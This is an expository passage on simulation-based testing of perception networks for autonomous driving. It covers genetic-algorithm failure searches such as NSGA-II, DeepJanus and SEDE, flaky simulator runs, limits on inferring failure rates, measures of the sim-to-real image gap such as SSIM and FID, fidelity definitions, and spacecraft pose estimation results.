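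Gradient-based optimisers don't suit this task well because most simulators cannot compute how an image changes with each parameter, and a network's output may change abruptly when the sun moves by one degree. Many testers instead use genetic algorithms, which need only a score for each input.

Suppose a tester varies the height of the sun and the density of the fog around a pedestrian, and counts an IoU below 0.4 as a failure. The algorithm starts with a population of random scenes. The simulator renders them, the network segments them, and a program computes the scores. The values here are invented:

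| Scene | Sun above the horizon | Fog density | IoU for the pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60° | 10% | 0.80 |
| B | 15° | 20% | 0.55 |
| C | 40° | 70% | 0.50 |
| D | 50° | 30% | 0.75 |

Selection picks parents, favouring scenes with low scores, here B and C. Crossover mixes their parameters. One child might take the sun from B and the fog from C, giving 15° and 70%. Mutation then makes a small random change, such as lowering the sun to 12°. The simulator renders the child, and its IoU is 0.25, a failure that neither parent showed. The algorithm keeps the lowest-scoring of the old and new scenes and repeats the cycle, often a hundred times or more.

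Crossover helps when a failure needs a combination of conditions, as it does here. Mutation introduces values that no scene in the first population had.

### Why the search needs two objectives

If the algorithm minimises only the IoU, the population soon fills with near copies of the same foggy scene. The tester has many images of one weakness and may never learn that the network also fails to detect people carrying umbrellas. A second objective therefore rewards scenes for differing from those already found. Attaoui and colleagues use two separate scores, one for the network's accuracy and one for the similarity between images. They compute similarity from image features that another network extracts, because comparing pixels directly could make a few scattered changes look like a new scene.

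Adding the two scores together would require the tester to decide in advance how to weigh accuracy against novelty. NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, avoids this by comparing scenes by dominance, where one scene dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Four example scenes have these values for IoU and similarity, both of which the search should minimise: E (0.2, 0.8), F (0.4, 0.3), G (0.5, 0.6) and H (0.7, 0.1). F dominates G because it is lower on both. None of E, F and H dominates another, so they form the first front and G goes into the second. In each cycle, NSGA-II pools parents and children, sorts them into fronts, and fills the next population one front at a time. When a front is too large for the remaining places, it keeps the scenes with the largest crowding distance, which measures how far a scene's scores lie from those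 of its neighbours.

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) points out that crowding distance doesn't guarantee varied scene parameters, because it compares only scores. The paper also explains that diversity is an awkward objective because it is a property of a whole set, so one image's contribution can't be known until the other images in the set are known.

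### Spending fewer simulations

Scoring each input requires a simulation. One of the two simulators that Fahmy and colleagues used takes 100 s to render an image, so rendering takes at least 69 hours in a search with 100 cycles of 25 images each.

A surrogate model reduces the number of simulations needed. It is a fast function, such as a small neural network, that learns from the simulations already run to predict a new scene's score from its parameters. If the genetic algorithm proposes 1,000 scenes, the surrogate can quickly rank them all, and the simulator needs to run only the most promising 100. Simulation exposes a wrongly predicted failure, but nobody simulates a scene wrongly predicted to pass. The tester should therefore also simulate some scenes where the surrogate is unreliable.

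Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used a related idea to test vision-based driver assistance. As Fahmy and colleagues describe it, decision trees learn during the search which regions of the parameter space are likely to be unsafe, and the search then concentrates on those regions. The branches of the trees also describe where the failures lie.

*Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a set of lecture slides (Stocco, 2026), describes a scheme that runs most tests in a less detailed simulator. A predictor, trained on scenarios that both simulators have run, predicts whether the less detailed simulator will agree with the detailed one. The detailed simulator runs only the scenarios where agreement is in doubt. Another method in the slides starts from a drive without any failure, looks for moments when a collision was close, and varies only those moments. This saves the time that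 a closed-loop test otherwise spends on uneventful driving.

### Pairs on either side of the boundary

Engineers may also want to know where failures begin. A method called DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar inputs, only one of which the network handles correctly. If a network detects a pedestrian with the sun at 16° but misses the same pedestrian at 14°, failures begin somewhere between those angles. Engineers can then judge whether the car will have to drive in such light.

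DeepJanus scores each input by its margin, which is the network's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other class. The margin is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. For each pair of inputs, the search minimises the product of their margins. If the network classifies both inputs correctly, with margins of 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.30, and the search can lower it by moving either input towards the boundary. With margins of 0.10 and −0.04, the product is negative, so the inputs are on opposite sides of the boundary. DeepJanus gives every such pair the same best score of −1.

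The other objective, which the search maximises, is

sparseness − k × (distance between the two inputs)

Sparseness is the distance from the pair to its nearest neighbour in an archive of pairs already found, and k sets how much closeness within a pair counts. The formula gives higher scores to pairs whose two inputs are close to each other but far from the pairs in the archive. DeepJanus also occasionally replaces the worst members of the population with random ones to escape dead ends.

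The archive accepts only pairs whose sparseness score exceeds a threshold, which the tester has to choose. Fahmy and colleagues object that finding a good threshold takes several complete searches. A threshold that is too low fills the archive with near duplicates, and one that is too high leaves the archive almost empty. They also note that DeepJanus produces example images, so a person still has to work out what the failures have in common.

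### Describing failures in terms an engineer can use

A rule such as "the network fails when the driver's head is turned more than 50°" is much more useful to an engineer than a folder of 500 failed images. The engineer can estimate how often drivers turn their heads that far, collect more training images of that kind, or move the camera. A rule-learning program can produce such rules directly from the simulator's parameters for each image and the network's result, but real photographs don't come with those parameters.

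Fahmy and colleagues designed SEDE to describe a network's failures on real photographs in terms of simulator parameters. They worked with IEE Sensing, a maker of sensors for car interiors, and used networks that the developers had trained on simulated faces and then fine-tuned on real ones. SEDE has four steps.

The method first groups the photographs on which the network failed by probable cause. For each photograph, it computes a heatmap that records how much each neuron in a layer of the network contributed to the output. It then clusters photographs with similar heatmaps, assuming that similar internal activity indicates a similar cause of failure.

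For each cluster, SEDE then runs three genetic searches in the simulator. The first produces varied images whose heatmaps fall within the cluster. The second searches near each of those images for one that the network gets wrong, and the third searches near each failure for an image that the network gets right. A rule learner needs these close pairs of failures and successes to find the exact limits of the unsafe region.

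The rule learner then turns the parameters into conditions. In the paper's example, the first rule predicts an error when the head's horizontal angle exceeds 50.34°. The learner omits any condition that the failures share with the nearby successes, so SEDE adds the full range of each missing parameter. For instance, if all the failures in a cluster show someone looking up, the description should include this, even though the network correctly classifies some images of people looking up.

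Finally, the simulator generates new labelled images that satisfy the conditions, and the developers retrain the network on them.

The study covered three networks. One marks 27 points on a face, and its output for a photograph counts as correct if the average error is below 4 pixels. The other two assign the head's pose to one of nine classes. A simple simulator with 13 parameters supplied the training images for the face-point network and one head-pose network, and a more detailed simulator with 23 parameters supplied the images for the other head-pose network.

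The photographs on which the network failed formed 31 clusters. PaiR, a genetic algorithm that Fahmy and colleagues wrote for the first of the three searches, produced matching images for 27 of them, compared with 23 for NSGA-II and 26 for an algorithm based on DeepJanus. PaiR replaces an image only if the new one fits the cluster better or makes the population more varied, so it needs no threshold. The comparison with NSGA-II is a little unfair, because the researchers gave NSGA-II only one objective, closeness to the cluster. One further cluster dropped out because SEDE found no failing images for it. The researchers suspect the cause was jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw.

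That left 26 clusters. To test the descriptions, the team generated 500 new simulated images from each one and compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on random simulated images.

| Network | Accuracy on random simulated images | Accuracy on images matching a description | Accuracy on real photographs, before and after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face points, simple simulator | 43.2% | 2.0–39.2% | 80.1% → 86.1% |
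| Head pose, simple simulator | 87.0% | 6.2–79.8% | 51.7% → 56.2% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0–66.6% | 51.0% → 69.7% |

Accuracy was significantly lower for 25 of the 26 descriptions, so nearly all of them identify regions where the networks perform worse. Their usefulness varies a lot, since a region with 6% accuracy needs attention but one with 80% is barely worse than average for that network. The test also took place entirely in the simulator. The descriptions apply to real faces only if the heatmaps match simulated images to the right photographs.

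The retraining results offer some support for that. For both networks that used the simple simulator, adding SEDE's images raised accuracy on real photographs, whereas adding the same number of random simulated images lowered it, to 77.4% and 44.3%. With the detailed simulator, random images raised accuracy to 55.6%, compared with 69.7% for SEDE's images.

The size of the gains is less certain. SEDE built its clusters from failures on the same real test photographs later used to measure the improvement. The team also retrained each network three times and kept the version with the best test accuracy, although they did this for every method. For the head-pose networks, all the test photographs show one person. A fair estimate of the gain would need new photographs of other people.

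The method also takes a lot of computing time. The three searches took 80 hours on average with the simple simulator and 400 hours with the detailed one, apparently for each cluster.

### When the same scene gives different results

A genetic algorithm relies on each scene having a single score, but many driving simulators don't repeat a run exactly, so the same scene can score differently each time. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that about a third of the scenarios run in CARLA were potentially affected in a study by Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*.

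Amini and colleagues, whose measurements Valle and colleagues cite, tested five combinations of simulator, driving system and type of test. They ran each random test ten times, with 1,000 tests for each of four combinations and 100 for the slowest one. The results varied even though they fixed the random seeds and made the simulator wait for the driving software. The neural networks gave the same output for the same input, so the variation came from the simulators or from their communication with the driving software. The team suspects timing differences and the noise that the simulators add to each image, but did not establish the causes.

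Test verdicts seem to change between runs much more often in complex scenes. For the BeamNG simulator's own driving program, the lane-keeping verdict changed between runs in 67% of tests in a small town with other traffic, but in 1% of tests on a single-lane road with no other cars.

Two members of the team watched videos of 40 tests whose scores varied between runs. Only one test showed something physically impossible, a street that vanished from under the car. In many others the runs differed slightly, with a collision in one and a near miss in another. Amini and colleagues argue that testers should keep such failures. This makes sense for near misses because real traffic doesn't repeat itself exactly either, and a car that avoids a cyclist only with lucky timing has a problem.

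This variation causes two kinds of error in a search. A scene that fails in one run out of ten will pass a single run 90% of the time, and the search then moves on. Even ten runs would reveal the failure only 65% of the time. A fairly safe scene may also get a terrible score by chance. An algorithm that always keeps its best finds will then keep that scene and its score, and breed new scenes from it.

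Amini and colleagues compared random searches that ran each test once with searches that ran it ten times and kept the worst score. Across 1,000 tests, CARLA's built-in autopilot had 203 lane-keeping failures with single runs and 611 with ten, while BeamNG's driver had 240 with single runs and 669 with ten. Pylot, a driving system that uses several neural networks, came too close to another car in 19 tests with single runs and 66 with ten.

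These figures show how much a single run can miss, but not that repeating every test is a good use of time. The repeated searches needed 10,000 simulations instead of 1,000, enough to run 10,000 different scenes once each. At least one pair of counts also looks wrong. For the autopilot's distance to other cars, the study reports 645 failures with ten runs per test and none with one. If 645 tests failed at least once in ten runs, 1,000 single runs should have produced about 65 failures or more.

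A reasonable compromise is to repeat only the tests whose results may change between runs. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from a scene's parameters and its scores so far, whether further runs would give different results. Searches with these classifiers needed between 3,631 and 4,420 simulations. The aim is to find bad scores, and these searches found worse ones than searches that ran each test once, though not quite as bad as those from searches that ran every test ten times.

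### Why the failures do not give a failure rate

Suppose a network misses pedestrians only in dense fog with the sun below 15°. These conditions might make up 1% of the parameter combinations in the simulator but only 0.01% of actual driving. The network would fail 1% of random tests in which every parameter value is equally likely. It might fail 70% of the tests in the last cycles of a good search. On the road, it would miss one pedestrian in 10,000.

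The 70% figure depends mostly on the optimiser and how long it ran, so it cannot serve as an estimate of risk. Nor is it a safe way to compare two networks, since the one with fewer reported failures may have been harder to search. Random testing in a simulator has a milder form of the same problem. Amini and colleagues, for example, drew their random tests evenly from the allowed range of each variable, although real weather and traffic are not evenly distributed.

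A search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate either. The rule that 3,000 tests without a failure support a rate below one in 1,000 applies only if the tests are independent and sample scenes as often as they occur on the road. An optimiser uses earlier results to choose each scene. Three thousand scenes chosen for their difficulty are probably better evidence than 3,000 easy ones, but the rule can't convert them into a probability.

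Descriptions like SEDE's can supply part of the missing calculation. In the worst head-pose cluster, the network failed on 93.8% of the matching simulated images. If drivers held their heads that way in 0.5% of camera frames, and the network failed as often on real images of those poses as on simulated ones, the cluster would add about 0.47 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Finding the actual share of frames requires observing drivers, and adding up the contributions of all the clusters would still leave out any region the search did not find.

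### How a search collects the simulator's errors

A network's score in a simulator depends on how well it would do in the real scene and on how much the simulation distorts the result. The optimiser receives only this score, so it will move towards a scene where a badly drawn shadow makes the network fail as readily as towards one where the network would also do badly in reality.

A network might find the pedestrian in all of 10,000 real scenes but fail in ten of the simulated versions because of rendering errors. A random sample of 100 simulated scenes would miss all ten about 90% of the time. A perfect search would return all ten, and all would be false alarms. A better optimiser wouldn't help, because the search already correctly finds the scenes where the network fails in simulation.

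If the network also had ten genuine failures that the simulator reproduced, half of the reports would be correct. The share of correct reports therefore depends on how common genuine failures are compared with those the simulator causes. That share should fall as developers improve the network, because retraining on real images removes genuine failures but does not change the simulator.

The simulator's errors can also hide failures. If pedestrians at dusk stand out more clearly in the simulator than in reality, the network will score well at dusk and the search will move to other conditions. The tester will then miss the real failures at dusk and have false confidence in the network.

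The published studies contain signs of the problem, though they don't measure how much a search adds to it. In eight of the 20 varying tests that Amini and colleagues watched with CARLA's autopilot, the car suddenly started to turn in circles, which they attribute to the simulator's software. A search for collisions would probably collect such runs, because a car turning in circles tends to hit things. Attaoui and colleagues warn that a network may score badly because a generated image is irrelevant, for example if it shows a scene outside the network's intended use. They adapted their accuracy score to separate out such images.

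The face-point network in the SEDE study was right on 80% of real photographs but only 43% of random simulated ones. The simulated set may have contained more extreme head positions, so the way the faces were drawn may not explain the whole difference. Still, a search for failing simulated faces would easily find them, and many would be poor evidence of how the network fails on real drivers. SEDE limits this risk by starting from photographs on which the network did fail and staying close to them. It can't do this for situations that nobody has photographed.

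A tester can also require a failure to appear in more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes *digital siblings*, a method that runs separate searches in two simulators and combines the results. Failures on which both simulators agree are expected to be more reliable. Stocco also concludes that agreement between simulators makes the detected failures more valid. If each simulator caused a false failure in one scene out of 1,000, independently of the other, both would do so in only one scene out of a million.

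Real simulators are unlikely to be that independent. Two programs that both simplify skin, cloth and shadows may mislead a network in the same way. Requiring the simulators to agree also discards any genuine failure that only the better one can reproduce, such as one that depends on headlight glare the other doesn't model.

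## How simulated camera images differ from real ones, and how the difference is measured

A search for failures returns false ones and misses real ones when simulated images differ from photographs in ways that affect the network. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out four visible differences between a camera recording and a comparable simulation: the image's overall look, the shape of the vehicles, the road markings and the depiction of other road users. They add that a visible difference may or may not change how the car drives. Other differences come from the camera and are harder to see.

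### Where the differences arise

A simulator builds objects from flat triangles and covers them with pictures of surfaces, called textures. Hair, leaves and loose clothing have more fine structure than a few thousand triangles can represent, and the same asphalt texture may repeat every few metres. Even simple shapes can be wrong. *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (2022) reports that real lane markings were clearer and thicker than the simulated ones.

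The simulator needs a rule for how much light each material reflects in each direction. Matt concrete is easy to describe, but car paint, wet asphalt and the reflective strips on a jacket send most of their light in a few directions, so a small error in the rule can move or remove a highlight.

Real light also bounces between many surfaces before it reaches the camera. A simulator that has to deliver 20 frames per second approximates most of these bounces, so the shade under a parked car may come out too dark or too even. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) describes an extreme case in orbit, where no air scatters the sunlight, shadows are pitch black, and sunlit metal is overexposed. A simulator may also simplify weather, for example by drawing the falling rain and the wet road but leaving out the drops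 on the windscreen.

The simplest camera model sends every ray through a single point. A real lens bends straight lines near the edge of the image, darkens the corners, and scatters bright light into flare. If the lens shifts points inwards by 3%, a pedestrian 800 pixels from the centre appears 24 pixels out of place. Real exposures also take time. A car turning at 10° per second rotates by 0.1° during a 10 ms exposure, which smears the centre of the image by about 1.7 pixels at the focal length of 960 pixels used earlier.

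The sensor then adds noise, mostly because light arrives in random amounts. A pixel's count typically varies by the square root of the number of photons it counts. A bright pixel that counts 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%, while a dark one that counts 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. Adding the same noise to every pixel of a simulated image would therefore be wrong in both bright and dark areas.

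Finally, the camera processes the image. Most colour sensors measure only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, whereas a simulator computes all three. The camera also smooths away noise, sharpens edges, compresses the file and adjusts the exposure. If the exposure takes half a second to adjust after a tunnel, a car at 20 m/s drives 10 m with overexposed images. Manufacturers seldom publish these steps in full, so they are hard to copy in a simulator.

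Research has focused more on the scene than on the camera. The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues includes 179 studies that try to reduce the reality gap. Only six of them model the physics of the camera, and two more model a camera together with lidar and radar, while fourteen model lidar.

### Appearance gap and content gap

Even with a perfect camera model and perfect lighting, simulated images would differ from real ones if the simulated streets contained the wrong things. *Meta-Sim* (2019) separates an appearance gap (how the same things look) from a content gap (which things appear and how they are arranged). *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* (2023) defines both gaps in terms of probabilities. The appearance gap is the difference between simulated and real images with the same label, and the content gap is the difference in the labels themselves, such as how often each class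 occurs and where the objects stand.

A simulated pedestrian who stands in the right place but has an unnaturally smooth coat is an example of the appearance gap. The content gap can exist even when every pedestrian looks right. Suppose a network finds 99% of nearby pedestrians and 70% of distant ones, on real and simulated images alike. If 80% of the simulated pedestrians are nearby but only half of the real ones are, the network finds 93.2% of the simulated pedestrians and 84.5% of the real ones. The simulated score is almost nine percentage points too high.

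If a simulated set contains too few distant pedestrians, a tester who knows the real proportions can correct the error by giving those pedestrians more weight. *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* uses the same kind of reweighting to train a detector. Reweighting cannot correct a coat that is rendered too smooth, because the simulated set contains no correct version of it.

### Why a network reacts to differences that people ignore

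A neuron in a network adds up many inputs, each multiplied by a learned weight. Suppose it sums 10,000 pixels, half with a weight of 0.01 and half with −0.01. Now suppose every pixel changes by one grey level out of 255, which a person would not notice. If the changes are up or down at random, most of the effects cancel and the sum changes by about 1. If each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, the sum changes by 100.

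Attackers can compute small changes to an image whose effects add up inside a network and alter its output. The changed images are called adversarial examples. A simulator's errors are systematic, though not tailored to a network's weights. For example, a simulator may leave out noise across the whole image or make every edge slightly too sharp, and the effects of such errors can also add up.

*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) uses this comparison to explain the engineers' saying that "photo-realistic is not real". The paper shows that two images with similar pixels are guaranteed to produce similar outputs only within the network's local robustness bound, the largest change to a given image that is certain to leave the output nearly the same. Outside this bound, two images that look identical to a person can produce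 different outputs.

Clean simulated images are a particular problem for a network trained on real images, because those all contained some grain and blur. The network may miss a simulated pedestrian even if the position, clothes and lighting are all correct. Its low score is then weak evidence that the scene itself is difficult. Chauffeur's larger steering errors on simulated images, described earlier, may be an example of this.

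Differences in labeling can also lower the score. People who label photographs usually skip pedestrians only a few pixels high, while a simulator labels every one. A network trained on the human labels learns to skip them too, so each one counts as a miss when the network is tested on simulated images.

### Comparing images pixel by pixel and patch by patch

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) divides image measures into those that compare a simulated image with its real counterpart and those that compare two sets of images. The first kind needs matched pairs, which take work to collect. For *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the researchers recorded 800 camera images from matching positions in each of three settings: simulated, real, and a mixture of the two.

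Pixel error is the simplest measure. The mean absolute error is the average difference in brightness between corresponding pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, where a higher value means less error.

Mean absolute error and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) both give every pixel the same importance. For example, a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels might show a pedestrian 66 pixels high and 25 wide. Making every pixel five grey levels brighter gives a mean absolute error of 5, while removing the pedestrian, which changes 1,650 pixels by 100 levels each, gives only 0.08. PSNR, which is higher for closer matches, is also better for the frame without the pedestrian, at 39 decibels compared with 34. Both measures also exaggerate the difference when a correct image is shifted sideways by a pixel or two, because every edge then counts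 as an error.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For each window it computes

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + K₁)(2c + K₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + K₁)(s₁² + s₂² + K₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness in the two windows, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, c the covariance, and K₁ and K₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. A score of 1 means the windows are identical. The first factor in each bracketed pair compares brightness, and the second compares the pattern of light and dark.

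SSIM is more tolerant of a uniform change in brightness. At an average level of 100, the brighter copy scores about 0.999. The copy without the pedestrian also scores about 0.999, even if SSIM falls to zero in every window that overlapped her, because those windows make up only about 0.1% of the image. But SSIM can be very sensitive to noise. If a wall is perfectly even in the simulated image but has noise with a standard deviation of 10 in the photograph, the score there falls to about 0.37 with the usual constants.

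Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a network trained on another task and measures the distance between the internal features. The weights of these features were fitted to people's judgements of which of two altered patches looked more like the original. LPIPS therefore handles small shifts and changes in texture better. Because it was fitted to human judgement, it is still a poor guide to differences that people ignore, and the network under test may respond to quite different features. Averaging over the image can also hide a missing pedestrian.

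### Comparing whole sets of images

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) doesn't need matched pairs. A network called Inception v3, trained to classify everyday photographs, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The method then describes each set of images by the mean m and covariance matrix C of these numbers, and computes

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the averages of the two sets, and the second compares how the images vary. With a single feature, the second term becomes (s₁ − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. If the simulated images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the real ones have 2 and 1.5, the distance is

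(0 − 2)² + (1 − 1.5)² = 4 + 0.25 = 4.25

Suppose this feature responds to greenery. The 4 could mean that the simulated trees are too pale, which is an appearance gap, or that the simulated town has too few trees, which is a content gap. FID adds the two together. It also does not measure whether an individual image is right. If a simulator put each pedestrian in the wrong frame, the set would contain the same images and FID would not change, although every pedestrian label would be wrong.

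FID tends to be too high for small sets of images, and estimating a full covariance matrix for its 2,048 features takes more than 2,048 images. *Cam2Sim* (2026) therefore reports FID together with the kernel inception distance, a related measure without this bias, and uses PSNR and LPIPS for matched pairs.

FID responds to some details that matter for driving. *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* changed only the lane markings on a simulated road. The FID between the images with the clearest and the blurriest markings was higher than the FID between those with the clearest and the second clearest. When buildings, trees and lighting also differ, the effect of the markings on the total may be too small to notice.

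### A measurement in Duckietown

Li and Okhrin (2023), in *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, used FID to compare simulated and real images of Duckietown, a model town for small robot cars. A trained driving program collected 6,000 images on each of five simulated maps and 10,000 images on a real track. The FID between the two sets was 198.82. They count anything above 150 as a noticeable difference, a threshold they attribute to the paper that introduced FID.

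They present this figure as the appearance gap, but it probably includes some of the content gap because the simulated maps and the real track had different layouts. They measured the content gap separately, by comparing how the car's estimated position and angle in the lane were distributed in simulation and reality. That comparison has a similar problem, because the estimates depend on how the car drove. The estimates were also rough, even in simulation, with typical errors of 4.6 to 6.7 cm in a lane 23 cm wide.

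The driving results suggest that a single distance between simulated and real images can predict little about real driving. Three driving programs did about equally well in simulation. The first found the lane with hand-written image processing, which Li and Okhrin had adjusted to the real camera. The second estimated the car's position with a neural network, and the third steered directly from the image. On the original real track, the first program never left the road, the second left it three times and the third once. With lane markings of another colour, the counts were zero, zero and seven. The counts are small, and the second program's better result with the new colour is probably chance. Still, success in the same simulated town carried over to the real track to very different degrees. An image measure cannot explain this difference because it takes no account of the program.

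### Measuring through the system under test

A tester can also measure the difference by giving matched real and simulated images to the network under test and comparing the results. If both sets of images have labels, the tester can compare the network's accuracy on each, as Ul Haq and colleagues did with the average steering errors of their three networks.

If a network misses ten pedestrians in the photographs and ten different ones in the simulated images, its average accuracy is the same on both, even though the simulation failed to reproduce its results for 20 pedestrians. Comparing the outputs image by image reveals these differences. This comparison doesn't need labels, but without them it can't show whether both outputs are wrong.

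A difference can appear in a network's internal features before it affects the output. *A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations* (Park, Pahk and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing images through the attention maps of a lane-detection network, which show which parts of an image its layers respond to most. This replaces Inception's general features with features that matter for finding lanes. A large distance may still be harmless, because later layers can discard the features that differ.

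### Four types of fidelity

Cheng and colleagues group these comparisons into four types of fidelity. Let x be a simulated image and x′ a real image that fits the same description of the scene. Let f be the network and fˡ(x) its features at layer l. The function D measures distance, and ε is the largest difference the tester accepts. The function S keeps only the parts of the output that affect safety.

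| Type of fidelity | Condition | What has to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input-value | D(x, x′) ≤ ε | The pixels |
| Latent-feature | D(fˡ(x), fˡ(x′)) ≤ ε for each chosen layer | The network's internal features |
| Output-value | D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ ε | Everything the network reports |
| Safety-aware | S(f(x)) = S(f(x′)) | The detections that matter for safety |

Suppose a slow car has one pedestrian close in front of it and another 200 m away. The network detects both in the simulated image but only the near one in the photograph. The simulated image still has safety-aware fidelity because the distant pedestrian is in no danger. The same is true if the network misses the near pedestrian in both images, since the simulated image has correctly revealed a dangerous failure. If the network detects the near pedestrian only in the simulated image, the image lacks safety-aware fidelity because it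 would give the tester false confidence.

The definitions are lenient because they require only that some matching real image exists. A simulated failure would qualify even if just one real image in a thousand caused the same failure. In practice, though, testers have few real images of each scene, often only one, so they are more likely to reject a good simulated image than to accept a bad one.

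To try out the definitions, Cheng and colleagues took 90 photographs from KITTI, a public set of recorded drives, and restyled each one in three ways. The first made it look like a CARLA image. The other two used an image generator that kept either the edges or the depth of the photograph. They ran three detectors on the photographs and the restyled copies, and counted the objects that a detector found in a photograph or its copy but not both. They treated only objects above a certain size in the image as relevant to safety, and acknowledge that this is a crude substitute for a safety analysis.

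They also varied the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the restyled images from 80% to 120% of the original in steps of 10%, which gives 125 settings. The table lists the number of safety-relevant disagreements at the best and worst settings.

| Detector | CARLA look | From edges | From depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
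| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

The choice of generator mattered much more than the settings, which changed the number of disagreements by at most 19%. The untouched images were among the 125, so the gain over them can be no larger. Cheng and colleagues chose the best settings on the same 90 photographs they used to count the disagreements, so some of the gain may be luck. They leave a test on separate images to future work.

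The CARLA-style images were restyled photographs, so they showed real cars, trees and streets. Actual CARLA images would also differ from photographs in geometry and content, so the number of disagreements could be higher. Differences in content caused a problem when the team used another generator, DALL-E 3, to create new images from written descriptions of the photographs. They couldn't control the number and position of the cars well enough to compare the images object by object, so they compared overall miss rates for nearby objects instead.

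### Why fidelity depends on the network and its use

For FCOS, the images made from edges caused about twice as many disagreements as those with the CARLA look, while for SSD300 the numbers were almost equal. Raising contrast and brightness by 20% was part of the best setting for FCOS on the CARLA-style images but part of the worst for SSD300. A claim that a simulator has high fidelity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the network.

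*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compares ten versions of a generator that turns label maps into images in the style of Virtual KITTI 2, a simulated copy of some of the KITTI drives. For 96 scenes, the study measured how closely each generated image resembled its simulated target, and how closely three networks' outputs on the generated image agreed with their outputs on the real photograph.

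The standard version had the best SSIM, 0.59. Another version scored 0.25, and its images were visibly broken. The steering network's agreement score, where 1 means identical steering, was also higher for the standard version, at 0.36 against 0.25. The order was reversed for the network that marks the drivable area. Its outputs on the photograph and the generated image had an average IoU of 0.38 for the standard version and 0.58 for the broken one. SSIM and the network outputs were measured against different references, so this isn't a perfect test of SSIM, but it does show that which of two image generators is better can depend on the network being tested.

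Safaei and colleagues argue that even matching outputs are not enough, because a network can reach the same answer from different parts of the image. They looked for a small change to each image that would shift the network's output by a set amount, and mapped the changed pixels. On 60 further scenes, agreement in output was almost uncorrelated with the distance between the maps for the real and generated images (−0.07 to −0.02 across the three networks). A network might steer by the lane markings in a photograph but by something in the sky in the generated image. However, a second way of computing the maps ranked the generators consistently with the first for only one of the three networks, so the maps are evidently noisy, and noise alone would weaken any correlation.

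Whether simulated images are accurate enough depends as much on what the network is used for as on the network itself. Suppose a network recognises simulated pedestrians from 40 m but real ones only from 30 m. The images are accurate enough to test the emergency brake from the earlier example, which needs to detect the pedestrian by 26 m. They would be misleading in a test of a system that should warn the driver at 40 m, even with the same network.

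### How much accuracy is lost: satellites in the laboratory

Spacecraft engineers have a well-controlled test of the reality gap because they have to train their networks largely on simulated images. A spacecraft approaching a broken satellite needs to estimate the satellite's pose (its position and orientation), but there are hardly any photographs to learn from. The public dataset SPEED+ contains about 60,000 simulated images of a satellite called Tango, and laboratory photographs of a physical model of it. *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (2026) reports 6,740 photographs in the "lightbox" set, which imitates soft light reflected from the Earth, and 2,791 in the "sunlamp" set, which has strong shadows and highlights.

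Church and Nikolian trained their networks on about 48,000 of the simulated images and no photographs. Their best system combined three large networks and processed each photograph in four rotations. Its average orientation error was 1.17° on the lightbox photographs and 1.56° on the sunlamp ones. The best earlier results they know of were 1.75° and 2.66°, from a method called EagerNet. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because EagerNet had to find the satellite in each image, while Church and Nikolian cropped the images using the known answers.

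They don't report the error on the simulated images they held back, so the exact increase in error from simulated images to laboratory photographs is unknown. It can't be larger than the laboratory error, since the error on simulated images can't be negative. For this system, the average increase was therefore at most 1.17° and 1.56°.

Other networks did far worse on the same photographs. These all learned from the same simulated images, and each looked at a photograph only once:

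| Network | Average error, lightbox | Average error, sunlamp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small network, fully trained | 3.60° | 5.19° |
| Large general-purpose network, only the output layers trained | 15.47° | 24.49° |
| The same large network, also adapted inside | 1.90° | 2.26° |
| Still larger network, adapted inside | 1.34° | 1.84° |

Some of these differences may reflect how well each network performs on any image, including simulated ones. *FastPose-ViT* (2025) offers a comparison that reflects the loss more closely. Its network matched the best methods on an older dataset, where training and test images came from the same source, but fell behind them on SPEED+. According to Church and Nikolian, FastPose-ViT and similar methods that compute the pose directly have average errors above 11° on the laboratory photographs.

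The content of simulated images can matter as well as their look. *DOPER* (2026) added 10,000 simulated images with new positions, orientations and light directions to the training set. The combined error in position and orientation fell from 0.201 to 0.123 on the lightbox photographs and from 0.202 to 0.103 on the sunlamp photographs. Because the lighting, the poses and the size of the training set all changed together, the result doesn't show which helped most.

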